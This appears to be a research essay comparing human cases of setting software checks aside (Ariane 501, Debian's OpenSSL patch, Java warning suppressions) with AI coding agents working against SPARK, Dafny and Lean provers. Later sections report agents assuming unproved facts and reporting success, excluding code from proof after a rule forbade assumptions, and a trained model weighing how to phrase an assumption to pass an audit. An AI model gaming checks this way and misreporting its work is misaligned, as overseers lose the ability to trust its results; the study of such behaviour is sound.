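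A 16-bit signed integer can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. The number being converted, the "horizontal bias", depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and had grown too large to fit, so the conversion raised an exception. The specification required a unit to shut its processor down after any exception so that the other could take over, but both units ran the same software and failed in the same way. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

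The engineers had examined every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because protection uses processor time and the project had limited the computer's workload to 80%. They judged that each of the three was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

On Ariane 4, the rocket's path during the first 40 seconds of flight kept the horizontal bias well below the point of overflow. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to conclude that the value would stay within its limit, so the conclusion may have been right partly by luck. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the horizontal bias grew in proportion, a peak of 10,000 on Ariane 4 would have become 50,000 on Ariane 5, and even a threefold margin would not have been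 enough.

The calculation that failed aligned the units before launch and had no purpose in flight. Ariane 4's designers had kept it running for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode so that, if someone halted the countdown in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that people had thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

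The engineers left out a protection because they relied on an assumption that was true of one rocket but false of the next. Nobody hid a warning or obtained a false proof, and the program detected the overflow when it happened.

With SPARK, the team would have had to deal with GNATprove's overflow message openly, for instance by stating the limit in a `pragma Assume`. The board found no reference in the actual code to a justification for leaving the three variables unprotected. The project's partners had agreed on the assumption, but the amount of documentation had "essentially obscured" it from any outside reviewer. A line in the source would have been easier to find, but GNATprove would have accepted it for both rockets, so someone would still have had to compare the limit with Ariane 5's trajectory.

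### Reviews and tests without the new trajectory

Companies and agencies at several contractual levels jointly decided which variables to protect. They also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial reference system. The supplier therefore had no contractual reason to test its units on that trajectory and did not do so.

The supplier could have tested a unit by putting it on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and feeding it artificial acceleration signals based on the predicted flight. According to the board, this test would have exposed the failure.

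The project had another opportunity to find the fault in its simulations of the complete flight. It originally planned to include the real units and feed them simulated signals, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. The engineers argued that the units would already have passed their own tests, that the test electronics could not produce precise enough signals, and that only a model could simulate a failing unit. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought it risky to assume that earlier tests, or earlier flights on Ariane 4, had validated the units for a new rocket. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the trajectory of the lost flight and reproduced the failure.

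The board credited review with catching "literally thousands of problems and potential failures" in other parts of the programme. But it called the review process for the inertial reference system a contributory factor, because reviewers did not fully analyse the software's limits or notice that the tests could not reveal them.

The board asked the project to identify every implicit assumption in its flight software about the values that equipment could produce, and to check these against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It also wanted reviews to include people from outside the project and to "consider the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made". A reviewer who only confirms that every `Assume` has a reason beside it would not meet that standard. The reason for leaving the horizontal bias unprotected would have sounded convincing to anyone thinking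 of Ariane 4.

### Debian's OpenSSL: the wrong line removed

Many programs, including web servers and remote login tools, use the OpenSSL library for encryption. To make a secret key, OpenSSL needs numbers that nobody else can predict. Its random number generator mixes unpredictable data, some of it from the operating system, into an internal state called the entropy pool. The rest of the process is deterministic, so anyone who knows everything that went into the pool can calculate the output.

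In April 2006 a user filed the report that became Debian's *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006). Valgrind is a tool that watches a program as it runs and reports, among other things, any use of memory that the program has not set. It was producing such warnings for OpenSSL's random number generator. Kurt Roeckx, the Debian maintainer, traced them to this statement, which appeared in two functions:

`MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`

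The statement mixes the contents of a buffer, `buf`, into the pool. Edge (2008) explained in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* that the statement's importance depends on which function contains it.

| Function | What the statement mixes in | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| `RAND_add` | Data that the caller supplies to make the pool unpredictable | Effectively nothing unpredictable enters the pool |
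| `RAND_bytes` | Whatever the caller's buffer held before the function filled it with random bytes | At most a slight loss of unpredictability |

Valgrind's warnings were accurate, because both functions did sometimes read unset memory. OpenSSL's developers had allowed this on purpose, reasoning that leftover data might add a little unpredictability and could do no harm. They also knew it annoyed people who used tools like Valgrind, so they provided a compiler option, `PURIFY`, that removed the statement from `RAND_bytes` only.

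*Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) reproduces the message Roeckx sent on 1 May 2006 to openssl-dev, a mailing list for OpenSSL's development. Roeckx quoted the two statements with their line numbers and suggested that the best option was to comment out both. Roeckx admitted having "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG", the random number generator. As far as Roeckx could tell, the change might only put less entropy (unpredictable data) into the pool.

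Someone with an OpenSSL email address replied a few hours later that unset memory did not contribute much entropy, and added, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." The next morning another subscriber reported having compiled OpenSSL with `PURIFY` and seen no warnings about its code. That reply showed that removing only the harmless statement could solve the problem, but the subscriber also seemed to support removing the other one.

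Roeckx removed both. Debian's bug tracker marked the report as fixed on 14 May 2006, although the later security advisory named a version uploaded on 17 September as the first vulnerable one.

After the change, `RAND_add` ignored the data it received but still raised its estimate of how much entropy the pool contained. `RAND_bytes` guards against too little entropy by returning an error when that estimate is too low. This check never triggered because the estimate no longer reflected the pool's contents.

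### How many keys were left

The main unpredictable input that remained was the process ID, the number that the operating system assigns to each running program. There were 32,768 possible values. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, found that the keys also depended on the type of machine and on whether a certain file existed in the user's home directory. They generated keys for three machine types and three variants of the file condition, which gives

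32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912

possible keys of each size. Generating them all takes hours to days. An attacker who has the full list can look up a server's public key, read off the matching private key and impersonate the server.

Ordinary tests of randomness would not have revealed the problem, because the numbers from any single run still looked random. Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have caught it. The weakness showed only when two runs produced the same numbers. According to comments under Cox's article, Luciano Bello discovered it by accident when a project that needed many prime numbers kept producing duplicates. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) describes finding the flaw earlier, nearly a year before Debian announced it, and not reporting it.

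Debian published its advisory on 13 May 2008, about 20 months after the first vulnerable upload. Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, told users to replace every key that OpenSSL had generated on an affected system. DSA, a digital signature method, needs a secret random value for each signature, so Weimer also advised users to treat any DSA key they had ever used for signing or authentication on an affected system as compromised, even if the key was made elsewhere.

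Installing the corrected software did not replace the old keys. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day and found 751 with weak keys. Their survey began four days after the announcement, and almost six months later, 30% of the servers that were vulnerable at the start were still vulnerable. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) cites a 2013 scan in which 31,111 computers that accepted remote logins still had weak Debian keys.

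This is a real example of what Hatton feared from edits made to satisfy a checking tool. The original code had an untidy but harmless feature, and the edit that removed the warnings introduced a serious fault. Hiding the warnings would have been safer. A reader commenting on Edge's article suggested adding an instruction that makes Valgrind treat the memory as initialized and does nothing when the program runs normally. This would have bypassed the check but left the random number generator intact.

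### What the mailing list could not review

Ben Laurie, a member of OpenSSL's core team, blamed Debian. In *The perils of security tools*, Laurie (2008) argued that distributors should send their changes to a program's authors instead of patching their own copies. Laurie also advised, "never fix a bug you don't understand", and wrote that OpenSSL's team would have laughed at the patch and then explained what a terrible idea it was.

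That is a little hard to reconcile with the encouraging reply from an OpenSSL address, although the OpenSSL team never saw an actual patch. Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, noted that Roeckx had probably not made clear that the question came from Debian or that the answer would determine what Debian distributed. Edge thought OpenSSL would almost certainly have rejected a formal submission. Edge also faulted OpenSSL. Laurie had said that openssl-dev was the wrong place to ask, but OpenSSL's website described the list as a place to discuss the library's development, and the address Laurie recommended appeared nowhere in the documentation.

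The two sides may have been discussing different things. The person who replied approved of removing the lines "if it helps with debugging". One of Cox's readers pointed out that this could refer to a temporary copy used for debugging, not the version Debian would give its users. Cox had not noticed that reading, and took it as further evidence that an email discussion cannot replace a code review.

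Roeckx's message also left out the names of the two functions. Without them, the statements looked like duplicates, and the `PURIFY` option around one suggested that the other was equally unimportant. Cox thought that OpenSSL's developer had probably answered without opening the file, and that a side-by-side comparison of the file before and after the change would probably have exposed the mistake. A critic quoted by Perrier (2008), in *something obvious*, pointed out that `RAND_add` no longer used the contents of the buffer it received once the statement was gone. That is suspicious in a function for adding data, even to someone who knows nothing about cryptography.

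By 2010 Debian had a patch that disabled only the statement in `RAND_bytes`, next to a comment explaining what the statement was for.

### Counting suppressions in Java projects

Two famous accidents cannot show how often engineers set checks aside. Suppressed warnings are easier to count, because the suppressions stay in the source code or in a tool's settings. But *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still reported that little was known about them.

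*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) looked for suppressed warnings in open-source Java projects. Of the 12,720 projects it searched, 1,425 referred to FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs, tools that look for likely errors without running the program. Developers can suppress their warnings with an annotation in the code, which has a field for a written justification, or with a separate settings file.

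| | Settings files | Annotations in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with suppressions | 168 | 91 |
| Suppressions counted | 8,298 | 2,943 |
| Average per project with any | 49 | 32 |
| Suppressions read by hand | 368 | 340 |

Some projects may have used both methods, so between 168 and 259 of the 1,425 projects (12% to 18%) had at least one suppression. Developers suppressed most kinds of warning at least once, but only a few kinds often.

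The counts differ from the number of decisions developers made. When a developer suppressed a whole category of warnings with one entry, the researchers counted each kind of warning in that category separately, so the 8,298 suppressions in settings files came from 5,139 entries. On the other hand, they counted only entries that named a type of warning, so they would have missed a setting that excluded a file from analysis.

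Liargkovas and colleagues read the two samples to learn why developers had suppressed the warnings. False alarms explained only a minor share of cases, though the researchers had expected them to explain most. A significant number of suppressions created technical debt, a shortcut that leaves work for later. Others followed from incorrect assumptions or from misleading suggestions by the tool.

Suppressing a warning does not necessarily leave a hazard in the program. A warning can be correct and still not matter, as when it concerns a naming convention or a method that the program never calls with bad data. Earlier studies that Liargkovas and colleagues cite put false alarms at 18% to 86% of all warnings, depending on the tool, though some researchers count correct but trivial warnings as false alarms.

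The reverse error, dismissing a meaningful warning as trivial, is also possible. Chang and DeLozier (2025), in *Enhancing Code Quality with Generative AI*, ran two checking tools on a public collection of C and C++ programs with known flaws. One program overflows a 50-byte buffer by copying 100 bytes into it, while a second buffer of the right size sits unused. One tool, cppcheck, warned that the buffers might be unused and that a pointer might be unset, but neither message mentioned an overflow. Someone who suppressed the "unused" warning as trivial would have lost a clue that the program was writing to the wrong buffer. A researcher classifying that suppression later might well call it harmless too.

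The Java study also does not include the total number of warnings developers saw, which is needed to calculate a base rate. A project's 49 suppressions would be about half of 100 warnings but only 1% of 5,000. A count of suppressions also misses other ways of setting a check aside, such as Ariane's unprotected variables and Debian's deleted line.

Open-source Java developers also work under different conditions from a team whose customer must accept each MISRA deviation. The figures therefore support only the conclusion that people commonly suppress warnings, often for reasons other than a false alarm. They do not measure how often people leave hazards in code, so they cannot serve directly as a human baseline for judging coding agents.

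### Why people did it and what restrained them

The best-documented motive in Debian's case is that Roeckx wanted to make the safety tool Valgrind usable again by stopping false alarms. A year after his question, a developer at IBM complained in *Valgrind complaining about unitialized data* (2007), another discussion on OpenSSL's list, that the library was "drowning one of the better debug tools available in spam". If thousands of harmless warnings appear whenever a program uses OpenSSL, the program's developers are likely to miss the few that point to real faults in their own code.

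That aim was reasonable, but a misunderstanding led to disaster. Cox reports that a user who complained to Debian about the warnings had already proposed a correct fix. Roeckx rejected it because other parts of the program caused the same warnings, which suggested that the fault must be in `RAND_add` itself. Cox considered this argument wrong but reasonable.

Reuse contributed more to the Ariane 501 failure than the limit on processor workload did. The software's good record came from Ariane 4, which could not reach the dangerous values. That record still made leaving the software alone seem safer than changing it, as it often is. The workload limit gave engineers a reason to protect as few variables as they could.

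The evidence that deadlines lead engineers to set checks aside is weaker than many people assume. Chang and DeLozier say developers ignore or suppress warnings for reasons that include time constraints, fatigue and a belief that the warnings are irrelevant, but they did not measure any of these. The inquiry board did not blame a deadline for the unprotected variables, and nothing in Roeckx's message suggests haste. Time pressure may still explain many ordinary suppressions, since adding an annotation is quicker than investigating a warning.

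The people involved took some care even when they made mistakes. Ariane's engineers analysed every risky operation before deciding which to leave unprotected. Roeckx admitted that he didn't understand the code and asked people who should have known it better. Because his question and the replies were public, others could later work out how the mistake happened.

Formal responsibility restrained people less than one might expect. So many partners shared responsibility for Ariane 5 that each could rely on the others' agreement. The board observed that the supplier was only following its specification when it made the units shut down after an exception. A contract can make a supplier careful to meet the customer's specification but give it little reason to question whether that specification suits the new rocket.

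Damage to reputation seems to have had a more lasting effect on OpenSSL's developers. In 2010 someone on the project's mailing list asked about the `PURIFY` option around the statement in `RAND_bytes`. Henson, one of the developers, gave only a provisional opinion and admitted to being "very guarded" about it because of its history (Rowe and Henson, 2010). Henson then asked a colleague who had edited that part of the code to comment.

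## AI coding agents writing SPARK at secunet

Coding agents can now write SPARK code and revise it until GNATprove reports no failures. The most detailed account of what they do when a proof fails is *The Prover Is the Judge* (July 2026) by Tobias Philipp of secunet, a German IT security company that used agents to build encryption and network software. The paper describes an agent that assumed what it could not prove and reported success. After a new rule forbade this, the agent excluded code from the proof instead.

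### How the agents worked

The team used two commercial models, starting with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and switching to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money. It noticed no change in quality. For each module, the agent started from a published standard or a plain-language description. It wrote tests, contracts and code, along with annotations that help GNATprove find a proof. Then it ran the tests and GNATprove and used the error messages to revise its work. For each failed check, it had to decide whether the cause was a real bug, a missing contract or a limit of the prover. It was supposed to try simple repairs, such as a narrower type, before giving the prover more time.

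A human supervisor gave general direction, chose between designs the agent proposed and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proofs. The agent got its knowledge of SPARK from a "skill", a file of rules and worked examples that it loaded before starting. An AI research tool produced the material for the first version, and the agent updated the file after each project.

The finished collection has about 78,000 lines of code and 1,600 tests, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 of its proof obligations. The properties those proofs establish vary greatly between modules.

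| Software | What GNATprove proved | Lines | Proof obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Correct results for SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519; mostly just no run-time errors for the rest | 33,100 | 34,820 |
| IKEv2, for virtual private networks | No run-time errors | 6,700 | 2,039 |
| TLS 1.3 and a chat client | No run-time errors | 15,000 | 3,496 |
| Certificate authority | Correct parsing of certificates and web requests; no run-time errors in the code that handles signatures | 17,300 | 2,696 |
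| SSH transport, for remote logins | No run-time errors | 3,800 | 1,190 |
| Hash map | Correct results | 1,800 | 5,039 |

"Correct results" means the code matches a mathematical model written for the proof. The agents reached this level only where the mathematics was simple enough to model. GNATprove did not show that the code for the encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers computes the right function. It also proved nothing about the security of the network protocols.

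A person wrote the hash map, so the agents account for 44,241 obligations. The hash map has nearly three obligations per line, while the SSH code has about one for every three lines. A large total can therefore come from one demanding specification or from a lot of code with very undemanding specifications.

### From assumptions to excluded code

The evasion began with ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key. In the agent's first version, some proof obligations failed. The agent added `pragma Assume` statements, which made the failures disappear, and reported success. Philipp does not print these statements, but ML-KEM does its arithmetic with numbers from 0 to 3,328, so one of them might have looked like this:

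`pragma Assume (Coefficient in 0 .. 3328);`

A human reviewer found the assumptions. The team then added a rule to the skill that forbade the agent to use `pragma Assume` to silence an obligation that failed because of weak code or contracts. The agent stopped using assumptions that way but began marking code as `SPARK_Mode => Off` in many places, so GNATprove had no obligations to prove for that code.

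The rule blocked one way of removing failures but did not make the proofs any easier. Philipp concludes that an agent will "weaken the question rather than strengthen the code" if that is the easier way to pass. A better tool sometimes let the agent pass without doing this. GNATprove's automatic provers could not prove two obligations, one of them in ML-KEM, but the agent proved both with Isabelle/HOL, a system for building proofs step by step. Philipp does not say whether the ML-KEM obligation was one the agent had silenced.

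This is good evidence that an agent can take both routes, but it doesn't show how often agents do so. The paper is one team's account of its own project. It has no count of the assumptions or exclusions and does not identify the model responsible. Human reviewers found the evasions, so the account would omit any they missed.

The paper compares the agent with a human programmer only on speed. A junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version of FrodoKEM, another key-agreement method. The agent's version took about six hours of supervision. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative and puts the saving at 20 to 40 times, with the lower figure allowing for review and work on the skill. Nobody recorded how often the developer assumed a fact or excluded a subprogram, or was tempted to.

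The agents received GNATprove's error messages while they worked, as a human programmer would, but secunet didn't train either model on its results. The episode therefore can't show whether rewarding a model for clean proofs would make evasion more common.

Philipp released the source code, proof files and skills, so outsiders can search them for remaining assumptions and exclusions. The paper says the collection assumes no mathematical axioms. It names two kinds of excluded code, the source of random numbers and the handling of network sockets, but doesn't give their line counts. The 49,280 proved obligations cover only the code that GNATprove analysed.

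### Why the team did not ban exclusions

Philipp thought a blanket ban on `SPARK_Mode => Off` would be wrong because some code needs it, such as the code that gets random numbers and network connections from the operating system. The team therefore relied on the skill's instructions and human review, and had no automatic check for either feature.

That is a sound argument against a ban, but it doesn't rule out automatic checks. The finished software keeps its sockets and random numbers in separate packages, so a script could allow exclusions there and send any others to a reviewer. The case for checking `pragma Assume` is even stronger, because Philipp's example of a legitimate need concerns only exclusions. Relying on the skill also lets the agent decide whether an obligation failed because of "weak code or contracts", and the agent updates the file that contains the rule. Philipp reports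 no case of it weakening the rule.

Requiring a written reason for each exclusion from SPARK, as NVIDIA does, would help a reviewer but might not restrain an agent much. In NVIDIA's sample code, the reason given for excluding a procedure is that it calls functions that are also outside SPARK. An agent that had wrongly excluded those functions could truthfully give the same reason.

A total ban on `pragma Assume` and `SPARK_Mode => Off` can work on small exercises. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a forum post by a hobbyist, describes 26 programming tasks with an automatic checker that rejects any solution containing either feature. The checker also rejects solutions for which GNATprove generated no checks, a mistake the hobbyist had once made. These rules don't prevent legitimate solutions, because the hobbyist's reference solutions pass without either feature.

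*A benchmark for SPARK proof work* describes how the same hobbyist later found four tasks with self-contradictory postconditions in the set being translated. No correct program could pass them, so an agent told to keep trying until such a task passed could succeed only by changing the task or bypassing the checker.

Another option is to limit what the model may edit. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025) does this with Marmaragan, a tool that asks a language model to add missing proof annotations to existing code. The prompt let the model change a package body only by adding pragmas, or loops and `if` statements that enclosed only pragmas. The model returned only the body, so it couldn't weaken the contracts in the package's separate specification file.

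But `pragma Assume` is also a pragma, and so is `pragma SPARK_Mode (Off)`, which switches SPARK off. Marmaragan's prompt gave `Loop_Invariant` and `Assert` as examples without limiting the model to them. Marmaragan counted a program as solved when GNATprove reported no errors or unproved checks, and Cramer and McIntyre describe no filter for assumptions. A safer version would list the permitted pragmas and use a script to compare the file before and after the edit, since the model may not obey the prompt.

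Protecting the tests leaves a similar gap. In *How to easily use AI Skills with your Ada projects*, Mairk advises programmers to keep tasks small and provide good tests so that the model does not "cheat". One programmer who replied had set up a workflow in which the agent writing the package bodies can't change the tests. That agent could still add an assumption, because assumptions go in the bodies.

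### Two defects that passed every proof

Two other mistakes in the secunet software did not involve evasion, because GNATprove reported no failures for the agent to suppress.

The first was in FrodoKEM, which comes in several sizes. Part of the method packs a secret message into 64 numbers. The smallest size puts two bits in each number, while the larger sizes need three or four. The agent's code always used two. This caused no run-time errors, and GNATprove had no specification of the correct encoding to check it against. The code also passed the published test cases for the smallest size. The team found the mistake when it ran the larger sizes' known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published results.

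The second was in SSH. When two computers connect, they agree on a secret, K, and compute a value, H, from the messages they have exchanged. They then derive each encryption key by hashing K and H with a letter, X, that identifies the key, and a session identifier. The standard requires this order:

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

The agent swapped two of the fields:

HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

Both versions run without error and produce keys of the right length. The opening handshake also seemed to work, because it depends on H and not on the derived keys. The team found the mistake when they connected the program to OpenSSH, a widely used SSH implementation, and the first encrypted packet failed. They needed an independent implementation for this test because two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without error.

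A contract stating the correct order would have let GNATprove find the error. But the agent wrote the contracts as well as the code, and could have made the same mistake in both. It also wrote tests, which Philipp did not audit separately. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish specifications in a form that provers can read, so that the agent would not have to write the contracts.

Rejecting assumptions and exclusions would not have caught either defect, and it does not guarantee a useful specification. *Fourteen proven cores*, a forum post about SPARK packages written by a small language model, reports 232 obligations, all proved and none justified. A reader who opened the code of one package found properties with names like `No_Component_Exceeds_Total` that no contract used. According to the reader, GNATprove had proved nothing about that package's main function.

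### Justified checks and a needless clamp at AdaCore

AdaCore had a similar experience with its own tool. AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes how Tony Aiello, a product manager there, asked an agent to translate part of a drone research system from C++ into SPARK. The agent quickly produced about a thousand lines of working code. When Aiello asked it to prove that the code had no run-time errors, it proved very little and "littered" the code with `pragma Annotate` justifications for the failed checks.

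Some of the code was impossible to prove because it was wrong. The original C++ did not properly handle a sensor pointing away from the ground, so it could calculate a nearly infinite or even negative width for the strip of ground the sensor covered. The agent copied this bug into SPARK. The tests were little help because they treated the old program's answers as correct. When Aiello and the agent later fixed the bug, they had to mark some tests as expected failures. The failed proofs were therefore a valuable warning, and the agent's justifications probably hid some of them.

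Other checks failed for more ordinary reasons. The agent had nested five loops and used number types with no useful limits. The only bounds GNATprove had for a sine were −1 and 1, which were too imprecise for one calculation. Aiello added a tighter range as an unproved axiom, supported by a written argument. The agent later proposed a similar axiom for another check, and Aiello judged it correct. The agent's use of an unproved fact was therefore reasonable here, though evasive elsewhere in the project.

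Aiello spent a couple of weeks, on and off, getting much of the code proved. The agent then completed the proof automatically, using a first draft of a skill based on that work. This suggests that the agent had justified the checks partly because it didn't know how to prove them. AdaCore sells SPARK tools and has an interest in showing that agents use them well, so its account of the failure is more convincing than its account of the later success.

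AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026) describes a later project in which an agent using the company's skill proved control software for a simulated rover free of run-time errors almost at the first attempt. To do so, the agent had added a clamp, code that forces a value into a permitted range, to the conversion of the gyroscope's readings. Aiello called the clamp "indefensible" and challenged it. The agent removed it and reorganised the conversion, and GNATprove proved the new version. A search for assumptions, exclusions or justifications would not have found the clamp, because it was ordinary code. As in the glider software, it could have hidden a reading that the program ought to handle.

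By August 2026, an AdaCore employee had reported a program with no `pragma Assume` and no justified checks. AdaCore's *memcp* (2026) describes the program, a memory system for AI agents built as a hobby project. An agent wrote all the code in just over a week, and a human reviewed it. The agent had ignored 148 warnings, which the human had to work through.

Some of those warnings pointed to missing information about code outside SPARK. For example, one C function returns the number of rows that a database has just changed. The agent declared it as an ordinary function, so GNATprove assumed that repeated calls with the same database would return the same number. But the number changes as the program writes to the database, so a proof that relied on the assumption could be wrong. The project's automatic gate rejects any change that leaves a check unproved, but a wrong declaration like this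 one produces at most a warning. It could have passed if the gate had been the only safeguard.

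## Language models working against the Dafny, Verus and Lean checkers

Nobody trained the secunet agents on GNATprove's results, so their evasions can't show what happens when training rewards an agent for a successful proof. The closest research on that question uses other checkers, mainly Dafny, Verus and Lean.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Verus is a verifier for Rust, a language used for operating systems and other low-level software. Both generate proof obligations for an automatic prover, as GNATprove does. Lean is a language for programs and mathematical proofs. The user builds each proof step by step, and a small core program called the kernel checks it. All three let users bypass proof in ways similar to SPARK's.

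| What the escape hatch does | SPARK | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a stated fact without proof | `pragma Assume` | `assume` | `assume`, `admit` | `sorry`, or a new axiom |
| Leaves a body unchecked while callers rely on its contract | `SPARK_Mode => Off` | `{:verify false}` | `external_body` | No close equivalent, though a program can run different code from the code in the proof |

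As in SPARK, these features also have honest uses.

### Changing the specification instead of the code

An agent can also pass by changing what the program has to do. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `Find`, a Dafny method that searches an array `a` for a value `x` and returns a position `i`. Its contract has three postconditions, written as `ensures` clauses. The first requires `i` to be either a position in the array or the array's length, `a.Length`, which means "not found". The second requires `x` to be at position `i` if that position is in the array. The third requires that `x` not appear before `i`.

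Without the third postcondition, a method that always returns `a.Length` would satisfy the contract, so Dafny would verify a search that never finds anything. The method would also pass with all three postconditions if someone added a precondition that the array is empty. Both proofs would be sound, but neither would show that the method performs the search the engineer asked for.

### A reward with a built-in audit

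Ma and colleagues, from UC Berkeley and Amazon's AWS AI Labs, used reinforcement learning to train five Qwen models to write verified code. The models had between 1.7 billion and 35 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Most of the tasks came from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. In code generation, the model received a specification and had to write both the code and its proof. In annotation repair, it received correct code and had to add only the proof annotations, such as loop invariants, which are statements that hold before a loop starts and after every pass. The model had up to 20 turns, in which it could run the verifier, read the error messages and submit any number of versions.

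A reward for passing or failing would give the same zero to a nearly complete proof and to a program that doesn't compile. Ma and colleagues therefore give partial credit. They sort the proof obligations into categories, work out the share proved in each and take a weighted average, Ω, which lies between 0 and 1. In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5 each, and loop invariants and termination 0.25 each. Suppose a task has four postconditions and two safety checks, and the model's program proves two of the postconditions and both safety checks. Then

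Ω = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

The obligations are counted before the model starts, so it can't raise its score by adding trivial ones, such as a loop invariant that only states `true`. But the fixed count doesn't protect against assumptions. Dafny reports no error for an obligation it proves from a false assumption, so a program that assumes everything scores the full 1.0.

Assumptions could also have distorted the scoring. For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues also tested whether the model's annotations could prove the intermediate facts in a reference proof that the model never saw. When they inserted those facts as extra loop invariants, Dafny could assume each one while checking it, and programs with meaningless annotations passed most of the tests. They switched to separate assertions, and the pass rate for those programs fell by about two thirds.

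An integrity audit deals with assumptions and changed contracts. Its specification check compares the submitted contracts, signatures and type declarations with the originals and fails any program that has weakened, added or removed a clause. In annotation repair, the executable code must also stay the same. Its proof check looks for new assumptions, unproved axioms and instructions that exclude code from verification. The complete score is

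score = Ω − 1 (if the specification check fails) − 3 (if the proof check fails) + 2 (for a full proof that passes the audit)

One repair task involved a method that copies the even numbers from an array into a list. The contract required the list to contain all the even numbers from the array and nothing else. In one submission, the model supplied the invariants for proving that the list contained nothing else, but not the one for proving that it contained all the even numbers. This honest but partial proof scored 0.6.

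The model's next submission was practically empty. Dafny reported success because an empty program leaves nothing to prove, but the specification was gone. The submission got 0.4 for obligations and lost 1, for a total of −0.6. The model probably made a formatting mistake, since it had just described the missing invariant correctly. On its next turn, it restored the program, added that invariant and scored 3.

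Assuming the result carries a larger penalty. If a program keeps its specification but contains `assume false`, Ω is 1 and the total is 1 − 3 = −2.

| Submission | Dafny's verdict | Ω | Penalty or bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest partial proof | Failed | 0.6 | None | 0.6 |
| Empty program, specification gone | Verified | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Specification intact, result assumed | Verified | 1.0 | −3 | −2.0 |
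| Sound full proof | Verified | 1.0 | +2 | 3.0 |

A reward based on Dafny's verdict alone would have treated the last three submissions as equally good and the honest partial proof as worthless.

A model that submits nothing scores −1.5. Without this penalty, more and more attempts ended with no submission during the first 20 training steps, because most early submissions scored close to zero anyway. Under Ma and colleagues' formula, a submission that changes the specification loses only one point and so never scores below −1, although they write that −1.5 is above the score of any dishonest submission. An honest submission that fails scores at least 0, which is better than submitting nothing or changing the specification.

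Only the best submission in an attempt counts, so the empty program did not lower the model's score. The model could also run the audit before submitting and find out which clause or construct had caused a rejection. This helps a model correct its mistakes, but it would also let a model try out ways to disguise the rejected code, using only one turn per try.

### The training results and a missing comparison

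Training raised the largest model's success rate on 124 unseen DafnyBench code generation tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%, or from 82 tasks to 116. A task counted only if the program passed both the verifier and the audit. Ma and colleagues reported the saved version from each training run that did best on those same tasks, so 93.5% is probably slightly too high. The smallest model improved from 13.9% to 27.0%.

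Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size. The rate fell during every DafnyBench run and ended near zero for the 35-billion-parameter model. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model stopped trying these routes once they no longer earned a reward.

That may be right, but the initial rate doesn't measure attempts to cheat. The models had not yet received any reward, and some failures came from harmless edits. In the even-numbers task, for example, the earliest submission failed the audit because the model had rewritten a `for` loop as a `while` loop. Part of the improvement could come from learning to copy the given text exactly.

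The study also reports no run that rewarded passing the verifier without the audit, which is the most important comparison for reward hacking. Ma and colleagues did test a simpler reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else, which reached 71.0% in code generation. But success required a sound proof, so a program with an added assumption still received 0.

The existing results show that a model can become much better at verified programming under an audited reward while detected violations become rare. They don't show whether rewarding Dafny's verdict alone teaches a model to cheat, or how much cheating the audit prevented. Testing this would require training the same model on the verdict alone, running the audit without using it in the reward, and counting audit failures during training.

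### A contract that no program can satisfy

One DafnyBench task, taken from a set of teaching exercises, contained a method called `q`. It takes two non-negative whole numbers, `x` and `y`, where `y` exceeds `x` by more than 2, and must return a whole number whose square lies strictly between them. If `x` is 4 and `y` is 8, no such number exists, because 2² is 4 and 3² is 9. Another method, `strange`, had the postcondition `1==2`.

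The exercise asked students why Dafny had accepted `strange`. Dafny accepted it because `strange` called `q` with 4 and 8, and no result can satisfy `q`'s postcondition for those values. A caller can prove anything from an impossible postcondition, as with the wrapper postconditions in SPARK. When the benchmark removed the code and asked a model to write it again, the exercise became a task with no correct solution.

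Early in training, the 35-billion-parameter model identified `q` as impossible. It wrote `assume false` as the method's body and added a comment that the method could not work for all inputs. Dafny reported every obligation discharged, but the audit rejected the assumption. The code also failed the specification check because the model had left out an unrelated method. The resulting score was 1 − 1 − 3 = −3.

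On its next turn the model produced 559 lines of reasoning. One passage was about whether a differently phrased assumption would pass the audit, though it also included the caveat that assuming something untrue is generally unsound. The model reached the length limit before submitting anything else.

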